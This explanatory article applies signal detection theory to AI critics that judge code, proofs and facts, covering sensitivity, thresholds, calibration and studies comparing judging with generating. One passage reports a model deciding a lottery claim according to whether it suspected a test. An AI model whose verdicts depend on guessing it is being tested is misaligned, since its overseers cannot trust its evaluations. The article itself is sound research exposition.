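# Measuring whether AI critics know when an answer is wrong

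## What a critic does and how its verdicts are scored

An AI critic is a model that reads an answer and judges whether it is right or wrong. The answer may be a computer program, a mathematical proof or a recommendation. The person or model that produced it is called the generator. Researchers also call critics verifiers, judges or reviewers. Most current critics are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and often the critic and the generator are the same model with different instructions.

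A critic can catch many errors because it can tell wrong answers from right ones, or merely because it flags nearly every answer. Signal detection theory, a set of measurement methods from psychology, distinguishes between these two explanations.

Code review is the use of AI critics with the best public numbers. GitHub reports more than 60 million reviews by Copilot (*60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a critic reviews every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) inside OpenAI, and that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. In a survey sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, nearly half of the engineers and engineering leaders said that their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026,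 *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

Critics also grade proofs and check chains of mathematical reasoning. Developers use them to train other models by rewarding a generator for answers that pass the check. How much a critic's mistakes matter depends on the use. Trębacz and colleagues accept false alarms in training-time checks because the aim there is to catch as many errors as possible. For the reviewer that engineers see, they let some errors through to keep false alarms down, reasoning that people stop using a tool that raises too many.

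The share of wrong answers a critic catches isn't enough to show that it can tell wrong answers from right ones. A critic might catch 99% of the wrong answers, but a program that labels every answer wrong would catch 100%. Overall accuracy can mislead just as badly. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a program that passes every answer is 95% accurate but catches none of the wrong ones.

Current models have this problem. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models short Python and Java programs and asked only for a verdict on each. Together they missed about 1% of the buggy programs, but they rejected between 1.9% (GLM 5.3 Flash) and 24.8% (GPT-6 Luna) of the programs labeled correct. Some of those rejections were justified, and the pooled false rejection rate fell from 10.6% to 3.7% after Farrag rechecked the answer key. The range was even wider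 for hardware code. According to Farrag's summary of Mahmud's *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed modules in Verilog, a language for describing chips, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, while they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory describes decisions about faint or uncertain signals. For a critic, the signal is a wrong answer. The theory developed in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, and its standard early text is a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets.

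In the theory, each answer gives the critic some amount of evidence that the answer is wrong, expressed as a single number. Wrong answers give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary enough that the distributions for correct and wrong answers overlap. For example, a correct proof with an odd step can look worse than a false proof that reads smoothly. The critic flags an answer whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Because the distributions overlap, the critic will flag some correct answers or miss some wrong ones wherever the threshold is set.

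Two rates summarise what happens. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct answers that it flags. From these come the two central quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

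Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in units of their spread. At d′ = 0, the critic flags wrong and correct answers at the same rate, so its verdicts do not help tell them apart. On a test with equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, a critic can reach at most about 69% accuracy when d′ is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 93% when it is 3.

The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two centres. When c is zero, the critic misses wrong answers as often as it flags correct ones. A negative c means the critic flags readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to flag. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to the question of when a model should act, calls a positive c conservative. That word can mislead here because, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) point out in *Prior Audit-Repair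 Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, a critic that is conservative about alleging errors is lenient toward the work it reviews.

The formulas for d′ and c follow from the picture. Both distributions are bell curves with a spread of 1, centred at −d′/2 for correct answers and +d′/2 for wrong answers, and the threshold is at c. The share of wrong answers above the threshold is Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position back into a proportion. The share of correct answers above it is Φ(−d′/2 − c). Applying z to these two rates gives d′/2 − c and −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

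As the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other and the distributions stay fixed, H and F rise together from 0 to 1. Plotting H against F for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a critic with no sensitivity, the curve is the diagonal, where H equals F. Better critics have curves that bow further toward the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer yields more evidence of error than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a perfect critic.

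### Two critics with the same accuracy

In a hypothetical example, critic A flags 90% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones, while critic B flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 |
| Accuracy, half the answers wrong | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy, 5% of the answers wrong | 61.5% | 88.5% |
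| Share of flags that are right, 5% of the answers wrong | 11% | 24% |

For A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.53 and c is −0.51. For B, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is also 1.53 but c is +0.51. Both critics lie on the same ROC curve, which has an area of about 0.86, and a developer could turn A into B by requiring more evidence before each flag. Comparing only their detection rates, 90% for A and 60% for B, would be misleading because the two critics distinguish wrong answers from right ones equally well.

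The last two rows of the table depend on the base rate, the share of answers under review that are wrong. If 50 out of 1,000 answers are wrong, A flags 45 of the wrong answers and 380 of the correct ones, while B flags 30 of the wrong answers and 95 of the correct ones. Most flags from either critic are mistaken because correct answers are so much more numerous. A person checking A's flags would work through more than eight false alarms for every real error, compared with about three for B. But B misses 20 errors while A misses five, so the better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

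The same arithmetic applies to Farrag's reviewers. Suppose 10% of submitted programs are buggy and each model catches 99% of them. Using the labels from before the recheck, about 85% of GLM 5.3 Flash's flags would be right, compared with only about 31% of GPT-6 Luna's. False flags can also have practical consequences. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

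Real critics often differ in both sensitivity and threshold, and a detection rate can then rank them in the wrong order. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested open-weight models on ProcessBench, a set of step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems that human annotators have checked. With explicit reasoning switched off, Ministral-3-14B flagged 96.9% of the wrong solutions and Qwen3.6-27B flagged 90.8%. But Ministral also flagged 69.1% of the correct solutions, against 18.5% for Qwen. This gives a d′ of about 1.4 for Ministral and 2.2 for Qwen, with criteria of about −1.2 and −0.2, so Qwen was clearly the better judge despite its lower detection rate. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also stress that a false-alarm rate is not enough by itself, because it falls both when a model discriminates better and when it becomes reluctant to flag anything.

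Accuracy can also change while sensitivity holds. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations against a user's stated requirements. Each flawed recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the models could always see the customer review that revealed the problem. The team varied the account of checking steps attached to the recommendation. When customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, adding a detailed account lowered pooled accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. The hit rate stayed at 99% or above, but the false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66, and c fell from −0.94 to −1.59 because the models needed less evidence to reject a recommendation.

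The rise in d′ in the audit by Chen and colleagues deserves little weight. When a critic catches every wrong answer, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so researchers apply a correction. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual one for people checking AI-assisted work. It adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of wrong answers, and does the same for false alarms. A critic that catches all 20 wrong answers then scores H = 0.976, while one that catches all 200 scores 0.998. With the same false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.8 higher on the larger test, even though the critic caught every wrong answer on both. In the audit, misses fell from about four in 285 to none, so the later d′ would be infinite without the correction, and its value of 2.66 depends on how many judgments of flawed recommendations the test included. The audit's conclusion is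 supported instead by the fact that misses did not increase while false alarms rose by half.

The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for wrong and correct answers. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone will change the d′ computed from a single pair of rates. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the assumption on three small language models answering factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. These models were not reviewing anyone else's work, so the result may not carry over to critics, but it is a reason to be cautious about the assumption.

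The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On one set of trivia questions, Cacioli's Mistral model scored higher than the instruction-tuned Llama model on a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads (1.97 to 1.39), but lower on AUC (0.713 to 0.773). Cacioli advises caution about the Mistral d′ figure, which was sensitive to how the analysis grouped the data. AUC requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but it requires a graded score for each answer, whereas d′ requires only a yes or no.

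### Confidence and calibration

Many critics report a confidence along with the verdict, and that confidence is another judgment to score. Psychologists call a judgment about the world, such as whether an answer is wrong, a type 1 judgment. A type 2 judgment is about one's own type 1 judgment, such as whether one's verdict was right. Type 2 judgments are part of metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the growing use of metacognition with language models.

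Type 1 and type 2 sensitivity are easy to confuse because critics report numbers in different forms. One critic may give the probability that the answer is wrong, while another may give its confidence in its verdict. A 10% probability of error is equivalent to a "correct" verdict with 90% confidence. But ranking answers by their probability of error tests type 1 sensitivity, whereas ranking verdicts by confidence tests type 2 sensitivity, which is whether the critic's confidence is higher when its verdict is right than when it is wrong.

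Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a critic's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a critic is well calibrated, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The most common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. An ECE of zero means average confidence equals the share of correct verdicts in every bin.

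A critic that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because all its verdicts fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy. Yet one verdict in ten is wrong, and the wrong verdicts have the same confidence as the right ones. A person with time to recheck only 100 of 1,000 verdicts could not use the confidence to choose them any better than at random.

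A second critic is also right 90% of the time, but out of 1,000 verdicts it reports 99% confidence on 800 and 54% on the other 200, and it is right at exactly those rates. Its ECE is also zero. Of its 100 mistakes, 92 are among the 200 low-confidence verdicts, so a person would know which ones to check. The type 2 AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.90 for this critic and 0.5 for the one that always reports 90%.

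The Brier score does differ between the two critics. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a right verdict counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The critic with constant confidence scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the one with varied confidence scores about 0.058. Statisticians split the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for sorting cases into groups with different success rates, and a term that depends only on the overall success rate. Both critics have a miscalibration penalty of zero, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the credit. Because the Brier score combines these parts, a poor score alone is not enough to determine whether the critic needs its confidence rescaled or cannot tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

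A critic can also have good type 2 sensitivity and terrible calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. The confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would trust answers that are all wrong. A user who learned the pattern could fix this by relabelling the two levels. Confidence that never varies is harder to fix, because relabelling it still wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

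In the restaurant audits, Chen and colleagues found that the model qwen3-next-80b had nearly the same average confidence when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9). For gemma-3-27b, the averages were 75.6 and 91.3, a gap wide enough to help a person decide which rejections to recheck.

Type 2 scores depend partly on type 1 skill. A critic that can barely distinguish wrong answers from correct ones has little information to rank its own verdicts, so a low type 2 AUC may reflect poor detection rather than poor self-knowledge. Servajean and Servajean therefore recommend meta-d′, which is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. They also recommend the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by the actual d′.

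### When "correct" is the positive class

Many papers count a correct answer as the thing to detect, which exchanges the names of all four outcomes.

| What the critic does | Wrong answer as the signal | Correct answer as the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a wrong answer | Hit | True negative |
| Passes a wrong answer | Miss | False positive |
| Flags a correct answer | False alarm | False negative |
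| Passes a correct answer | Correct rejection | True positive |

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports that language models have a high false negative rate, meaning that they often reject correct code. In signal detection with errors as the signal, this is a high false-alarm rate. When a paper treats correct code as the positive case, as this one does, its true negative rate is the hit rate H, and 1 minus its true positive rate is the false-alarm rate F.

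Treating correct answers rather than wrong ones as the signal leaves sensitivity, d′, unchanged and reverses the sign of the criterion, c. The hit rate becomes 1 − F and the false-alarm rate becomes 1 − H. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p), the new d′ is z(H) − z(F), as before, and the new c is ½[z(H) + z(F)], the negative of the old one. Cacioli's paper treats correct answers as the signal, so a negative criterion there means the critic leans toward accepting answers as correct.

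Researchers hold three views of what determines a critic's verdicts. The first is that judging an answer is easier than producing one, so a critic can recognise errors in work it could not have done itself. The second is that a critic can tell right answers from wrong ones only on questions it could answer itself. The third is that many verdicts depend mostly on where the critic's threshold for rejecting an answer is set, and little on whether the particular answer is right.

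## The view that judging an answer is easier than producing one

The oldest argument that a critic can know more than a generator comes from computation. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, whereas checking a finished grid takes one pass through the rows, columns and boxes. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives further examples, including questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. Answering one may take a search through hundreds of sites, but checking a proposed answer often takes far less.

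Complexity theory makes the idea precise with NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Most theorists believe that finding the solutions sometimes takes much longer, but nobody has proved it. In the NP problem 3-SAT, the task is to set true-or-false variables so that every condition on a long list holds. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass down the list, but many researchers had assumed that finding one that works takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted that assumption with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic posted its own refutation; the blog Computational Complexity (2026) covered both results. The computer-checked proof means that finding a solution takes less time in the worst case than those researchers had assumed, although no known method makes it as fast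 as checking.

We can't tell what a language model has learned from facts about the best possible algorithm. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives more direct evidence from experiments on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The models learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones accurately but could not generate valid routes, even though each route's score came from the model's own generation probabilities. This can happen because training can raise a valid route's probability much more than an invalid one's and still leave it too low for the route ever to appear.

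The asymmetry does not hold for every task. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as doing the addition, and that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. The asymmetry also depends on preparation. A program can be checked quickly with a good set of test cases, but checking it only by reading the code may take as long as writing it. A critic's success on code is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it could run tests.

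### Recognition and recall

People often recognise a name they could not recall, and language models show a similar pattern. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer without reasoning first.

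Recall was especially poor when a question reversed the order of the source text. After reading that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model may be able to say where Oasis first played, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the models chose from four options, however, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models.

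Multiple choice is easier than the task most critics face, because the model only has to pick the best option, not decide whether a single answer is good enough. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, came closer to the critic's task. They asked three small open-weight models roughly 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They then ranked the answers in several ways, including by the model's probability of generating each answer and by the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The second method ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the first for every model and every type of question.

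A simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained on the models' internal activations did better still. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. This is strong evidence that a model can contain information it almost never outputs. It is weaker evidence about critics, because the classifier was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and a model's stated verdict may not draw on the same information.

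Letting a model reason before it answers narrows the gap between recognizing a fact and recalling it. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models built to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. With reasoning, GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions shrank from nine percentage points to two. Part of a critic's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a generator that had to answer without reasoning first.

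A verdict is also a smaller output than an answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue in *The Future of Facts* that judging usually means choosing between two words, while producing an answer requires a sequence of word fragments, any of which can go wrong. If a model gets each of ten fragments right with probability 0.95, it gets the whole answer right only about 60% of the time. But guessing is right half the time on a yes/no question and almost never on an open one, so accuracy at judging and accuracy at answering are not directly comparable.

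### A lower bound on generation errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of the claim that producing an answer is at least as hard as judging one. Their theorem applies to base models, which have learned to imitate a body of text but have had no further training as assistants.

They divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then turn the base model into a classifier, which calls an output valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test for this classifier is an even mixture of valid outputs from the training distribution and errors picked uniformly at random. If err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on this "is it valid?" test, and err is the probability that the model generates an error, then

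err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The result requires that the training distribution contain no errors. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to outputs above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual training of base models keeps δ small. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so this term is about 0.005 in the version of the theorem for questions.

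On an even mixture, twice the classifier's error rate equals its false-alarm rate plus its miss rate, F + (1 − H). Both kinds of mistake imply errors in generation. Every error that the classifier passes has a generation probability above 1/|E|, so if it passes 10% of all possible errors, the model must generate those errors at least 10% of the time. If the classifier also flags 30% of the valid outputs, a calibrated model assigns about 30% of its probability to outputs below the threshold. Valid outputs can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so nearly all of it goes to errors. In total, the model generates errors at least about 40% of the time.

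Rearranging the bound shows that H − F is at least 1 − err, the model's rate of valid outputs, minus the two small terms. But a critic can reach that level with no knowledge beyond the generator's. Suppose a model can produce the correct answer to half of the questions, judges answers to those questions perfectly, and guesses on the rest. Its H − F is 0.5, the same as its generation skill. The theorem therefore ensures that a model is about as good at judging answers as at producing them, but not that it is better at judging.

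For a critic trained in practice, even that much is uncertain. Training a base model to be an assistant can spoil its calibration and make δ large. A working critic also responds to instructions instead of applying a threshold to generation probabilities, and it could do worse than the theoretical classifier without contradicting the proof. Random errors are often easier to spot than the errors of a capable generator. Even in theory, the advantage depends on having many wrong alternatives. The factor of 2 in the bound falls to 1 on questions with exactly two possible answers, one of them correct.

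In another formal setting, judging is the harder task. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, considered a detector that is given only true statements and must eventually decide whether a model's outputs include any false ones. They proved that this is possible only if the detector could also identify the full set of true statements, which it usually can't. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that an algorithm can always learn to generate new true statements from the same kind of examples. Detection is harder because the detector must judge whatever the model outputs, while a generator can keep to safe statements. If the detector is also given false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible in every case Karbasi and colleagues considered.

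### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers rarely know how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They trained eight open-weight models on the sentences, a smaller one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to produce the facts and to judge statements about them. They asked both whether a statement was correct and whether it was incorrect, to limit the effect of any tendency to answer yes.

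In every family and at both sizes, the models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. At some stages they judged well above chance but produced almost no correct answers. The gap between the two abilities shrank as training continued, although Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end. Training loss, the standard measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher point. Larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts kept more of their ability to judge them.

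In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models soon stopped producing the old answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted both the old answer and the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. A model in this state would not give the outdated answer if asked the question directly, but would fail to catch it as a critic, so producing is the more reliable ability in this case. The training sentences never stated that the old answer had become wrong, so the models lacked the labelled false statements that detectors need, according to the proof by Karbasi and colleagues.

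The experiments establish the order of learning, but not what the models learn first. A model might accept a statement because it has often seen the names in it together, without knowing the fact well. That would also explain why it accepts both the old and the new answer, since it has seen both pairings many times. The control questions would not rule this out. They paired a real problem with an invented answer, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, and a model could reject that from what it knows about malaria.

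### Basketball scores, share prices and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real figures from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. There is more text online about the share index than about the other two, least about the lottery, and less about older events. The results followed the same order as with the invented facts. The models could neither produce the most obscure figures nor judge answers about them. They could judge answers about better-covered figures but not reliably produce them, and could do both for the best-covered ones.

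For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. With a wrong score as the signal, H is 0.88 and F is 0.20, which gives

d′ = z(0.88) − z(0.20) ≈ 1.17 + 0.84 ≈ 2.0

c = −½[z(0.88) + z(0.20)] ≈ −½(1.17 − 0.84) ≈ −0.17

The model distinguished false scores from true ones fairly well and leaned slightly toward flagging. Given the margins of error on the two rates, d′ could plausibly range from about 1.7 to 2.3, and c from about −0.33 to 0, so that lean may not be real.

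Here, the models were better at judging answers than producing them. H − F is 0.68, compared with 0.50 for a model that knew only the scores it could produce and guessed about the rest. Part of this difference may come from partial memory. The false scores were up to ten points off, so a model that remembered only who won, or roughly by how much, could reject some of them but would get no credit when asked for the exact score. The GPT 5.4 models also sometimes refused to produce an answer but never refused to judge one, which can make them look worse at producing answers than they are.

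The difference could still be useful. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it gives the right answer half the time. If they ask it to judge each claim separately, and the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the true claim 70% of the time and only the false claim 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, which leaves the dispute unsettled but shows them that the model is unreliable on this question.

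Averaged over all three subjects, the models leaned toward accepting statements. The table shows what happened when Davidson and colleagues raised reasoning effort from low to medium. A positive c means a lean toward accepting. The d′ and c values are rough because they come from averaged rates.

| Model | Produces the answer | Accepts true statements | Rejects false statements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
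| GPT 5.4 | 45% → 45% | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% | 1.3 → 1.6 | 0.3 → 0.5 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% → 31% | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% | 0.7 → 1.2 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% → 0% | 49% → 69% | 29% → 17% | below chance | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 64% | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% | 1.9 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% → 62% | 89% → 90% | 75% → 77% | 1.9 → 2.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% → 35% | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% | 0.9 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.0 |

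More reasoning made the GPT models more likely to say yes to both true and false statements. Davidson and colleagues conclude that it did not meaningfully improve judging overall, since GPT 5.4 Mini's accuracy on an even mixture of the two rose only from 63% to 67%. The d′ values are more favourable to reasoning. Mini's d′ rose by about half a point, which would give 72% accuracy with a neutral threshold, but the model also became less likely to flag statements as false, and this cancelled much of the gain. The larger Gemini models barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stopped favouring yes, mostly because it accepted fewer true statements.

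Davidson and colleagues found that generation skill stayed flat in every model when reasoning effort rose from low to medium. Calderon and colleagues found large gains from reasoning, but they compared it with no reasoning. Most of the gain may come from the first small amount of reasoning, which would explain the apparent conflict.

The smaller models in both families are distilled, meaning they learned partly by imitating larger ones. Davidson and colleagues measured the bias toward yes as the share of true statements accepted minus the share of false ones rejected. At low effort, this bias rose from −1 point in the largest Gemini model to 14 in the middle one and 22 in the smallest. In the GPT family, it was 18 points in the largest model and about the same in the smaller ones. The models also differ in size and other respects, so distillation may not have caused the increase in the Gemini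 family.

Davidson and colleagues also found that the gap between judging and producing was wider in smaller models. In the GPT family it grew from 28 points to 39, but the 39-point gap is misleading because it comes from GPT 5.4 Nano, which produced no correct answers, often because it refused, and judged correctly only 39% of the time, worse than a coin flip. A model can therefore have a large gap and still be useless as a critic.

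Some verdicts had little to do with the figures. When asked about a lottery draw from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers in one case, reasoning that statements in such prompts are often accurate. In another case it rejected them, reasoning that such specific numbers were probably made up to test it.

### Which wrong answers the critic sees

A critic's measured sensitivity depends heavily on the wrong answers in the test. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can reject "Banana" as the French capital much more easily than "London". They measured this effect with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. Some false statements gave a chart position to a random song from that week's top ten, while others gave it to the song that had held the position in a nearby week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected the songs from nearby weeks less often, especially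 those from just one week away.

GPT 5.4's odds of correctly rejecting a song were about 40% lower when the song came from a nearby week than when it was chosen at random. A model that rejected 80% of the random songs would reject only about 70% of those from nearby weeks. If it accepted true statements at the same rate in both tests, its d′ would be about 0.3 lower on the nearby-week test, even though the model and its knowledge would be the same.

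In practice, a critic reviews errors made by a generator, which is often the same model. Gekhman and colleagues drew their wrong answers from the model being tested because random ones would often have been too easy to reject. One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's most likely answer was "BMW". When asked to judge that answer, the model gave it a 94% chance of being correct. It gave 98% to "BMW Group", the same as to the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", but almost no chance to "Stellantis", another carmaker. If a test used "Stellantis" as the wrong answer, the model would appear to know who makes the bus, even though it could not tell the correct answer from its own mistake.

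## The view that a critic knows only what it could work out itself

Suppose a critic reads two solutions to a hard physics problem. Both are a page long, use the right vocabulary and end in a number, but one of the numbers is wrong. If the critic cannot derive the number itself, and cannot follow either derivation well enough to find a bad step, it can judge the solutions only by how they look. Because they look alike, it cannot tell them apart at any threshold, and its d′ on such pairs is zero.

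A critic can spot some errors from how an answer looks, because careless work often contains contradictions or arithmetic slips. But better generators make fewer of these slips, and their remaining errors tend to read well. On this view, a critic's skill at generating answers limits its sensitivity, and this limit matters more as generators improve. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) bases its test of AI judges on a similar idea, that a model that cannot answer a question consistently should also struggle to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

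### Solving the problem and comparing answers

The simplest critic of this sort ignores the reasoning in front of it, solves the problem from scratch and flags any answer that differs from its own. Let p be its generation skill, and let q be the chance that, when its own answer is wrong, it has made the same mistake as the generator. It flags a correct answer whenever its own is wrong, and it passes a wrong answer only when it shares the mistake. So

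F = 1 − p

H = 1 − (1 − p)q

H − F = p − (1 − p)q

If the two models never share a mistake, H − F equals p, so the critic separates wrong answers from correct ones exactly as well as it solves problems. Shared mistakes lower H − F, but the hit rate can still be high. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the critic catches 92% of wrong answers but also flags 80% of correct ones. A critic that is bad at the subject can therefore flag nearly everything even if it has no bias toward flagging.

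### Fifteen models as generators and critics

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how a critic's accuracy depends on its own ability to solve problems. They used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Each model served as both generator and critic. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 multiple-choice knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems.

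Each model answered each problem 64 times. The share of correct attempts measured the model's generation skill on that problem, and the average share across all 15 models measured the problem's difficulty. For review, the researchers picked eight of the 64 answers, four correct and four wrong where possible. The critics did not see the right answer, and they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

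Zhou and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, but H and F keep their earlier meanings here. The study's summary score is balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F. It is 0.5 for a critic that guesses at random or flags every answer.

Harder problems raised the false-alarm rate, while the hit rate showed no consistent trend. A critic that solves the problem itself and compares answers would show the same pattern, as long as it rarely made the same mistakes as the generator, because F rises as p falls while H barely changes.

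In one case, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the right colour. The small model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly. GPT-4o, acting as critic, accepted that two of the six outcomes were favourable, but then gave 1/5 as the correct answer and flagged the solution.

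To find out how common this was, the researchers sampled GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty. They had GPT-4.1-mini search the false alarms, where GPT-4o had flagged a correct answer, for places where GPT-4o had worked on the problem itself and made a mistake. On the hard set, 39.1% of the false alarms contained one, so the problem is common, but by this count most false alarms had no such mistake. Because the researchers didn't run the same search on the correct answers that GPT-4o passed, it's hard to say how many of the mistakes caused the false alarms.

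The generator's skill mattered more for the hit rate. On mathematics problems that every generator got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the critics showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues attribute this pattern to the kinds of errors the generators made. In a sample of wrong answers, those from stronger generators less often contradicted themselves, contained basic mathematical mistakes or lacked a final answer.

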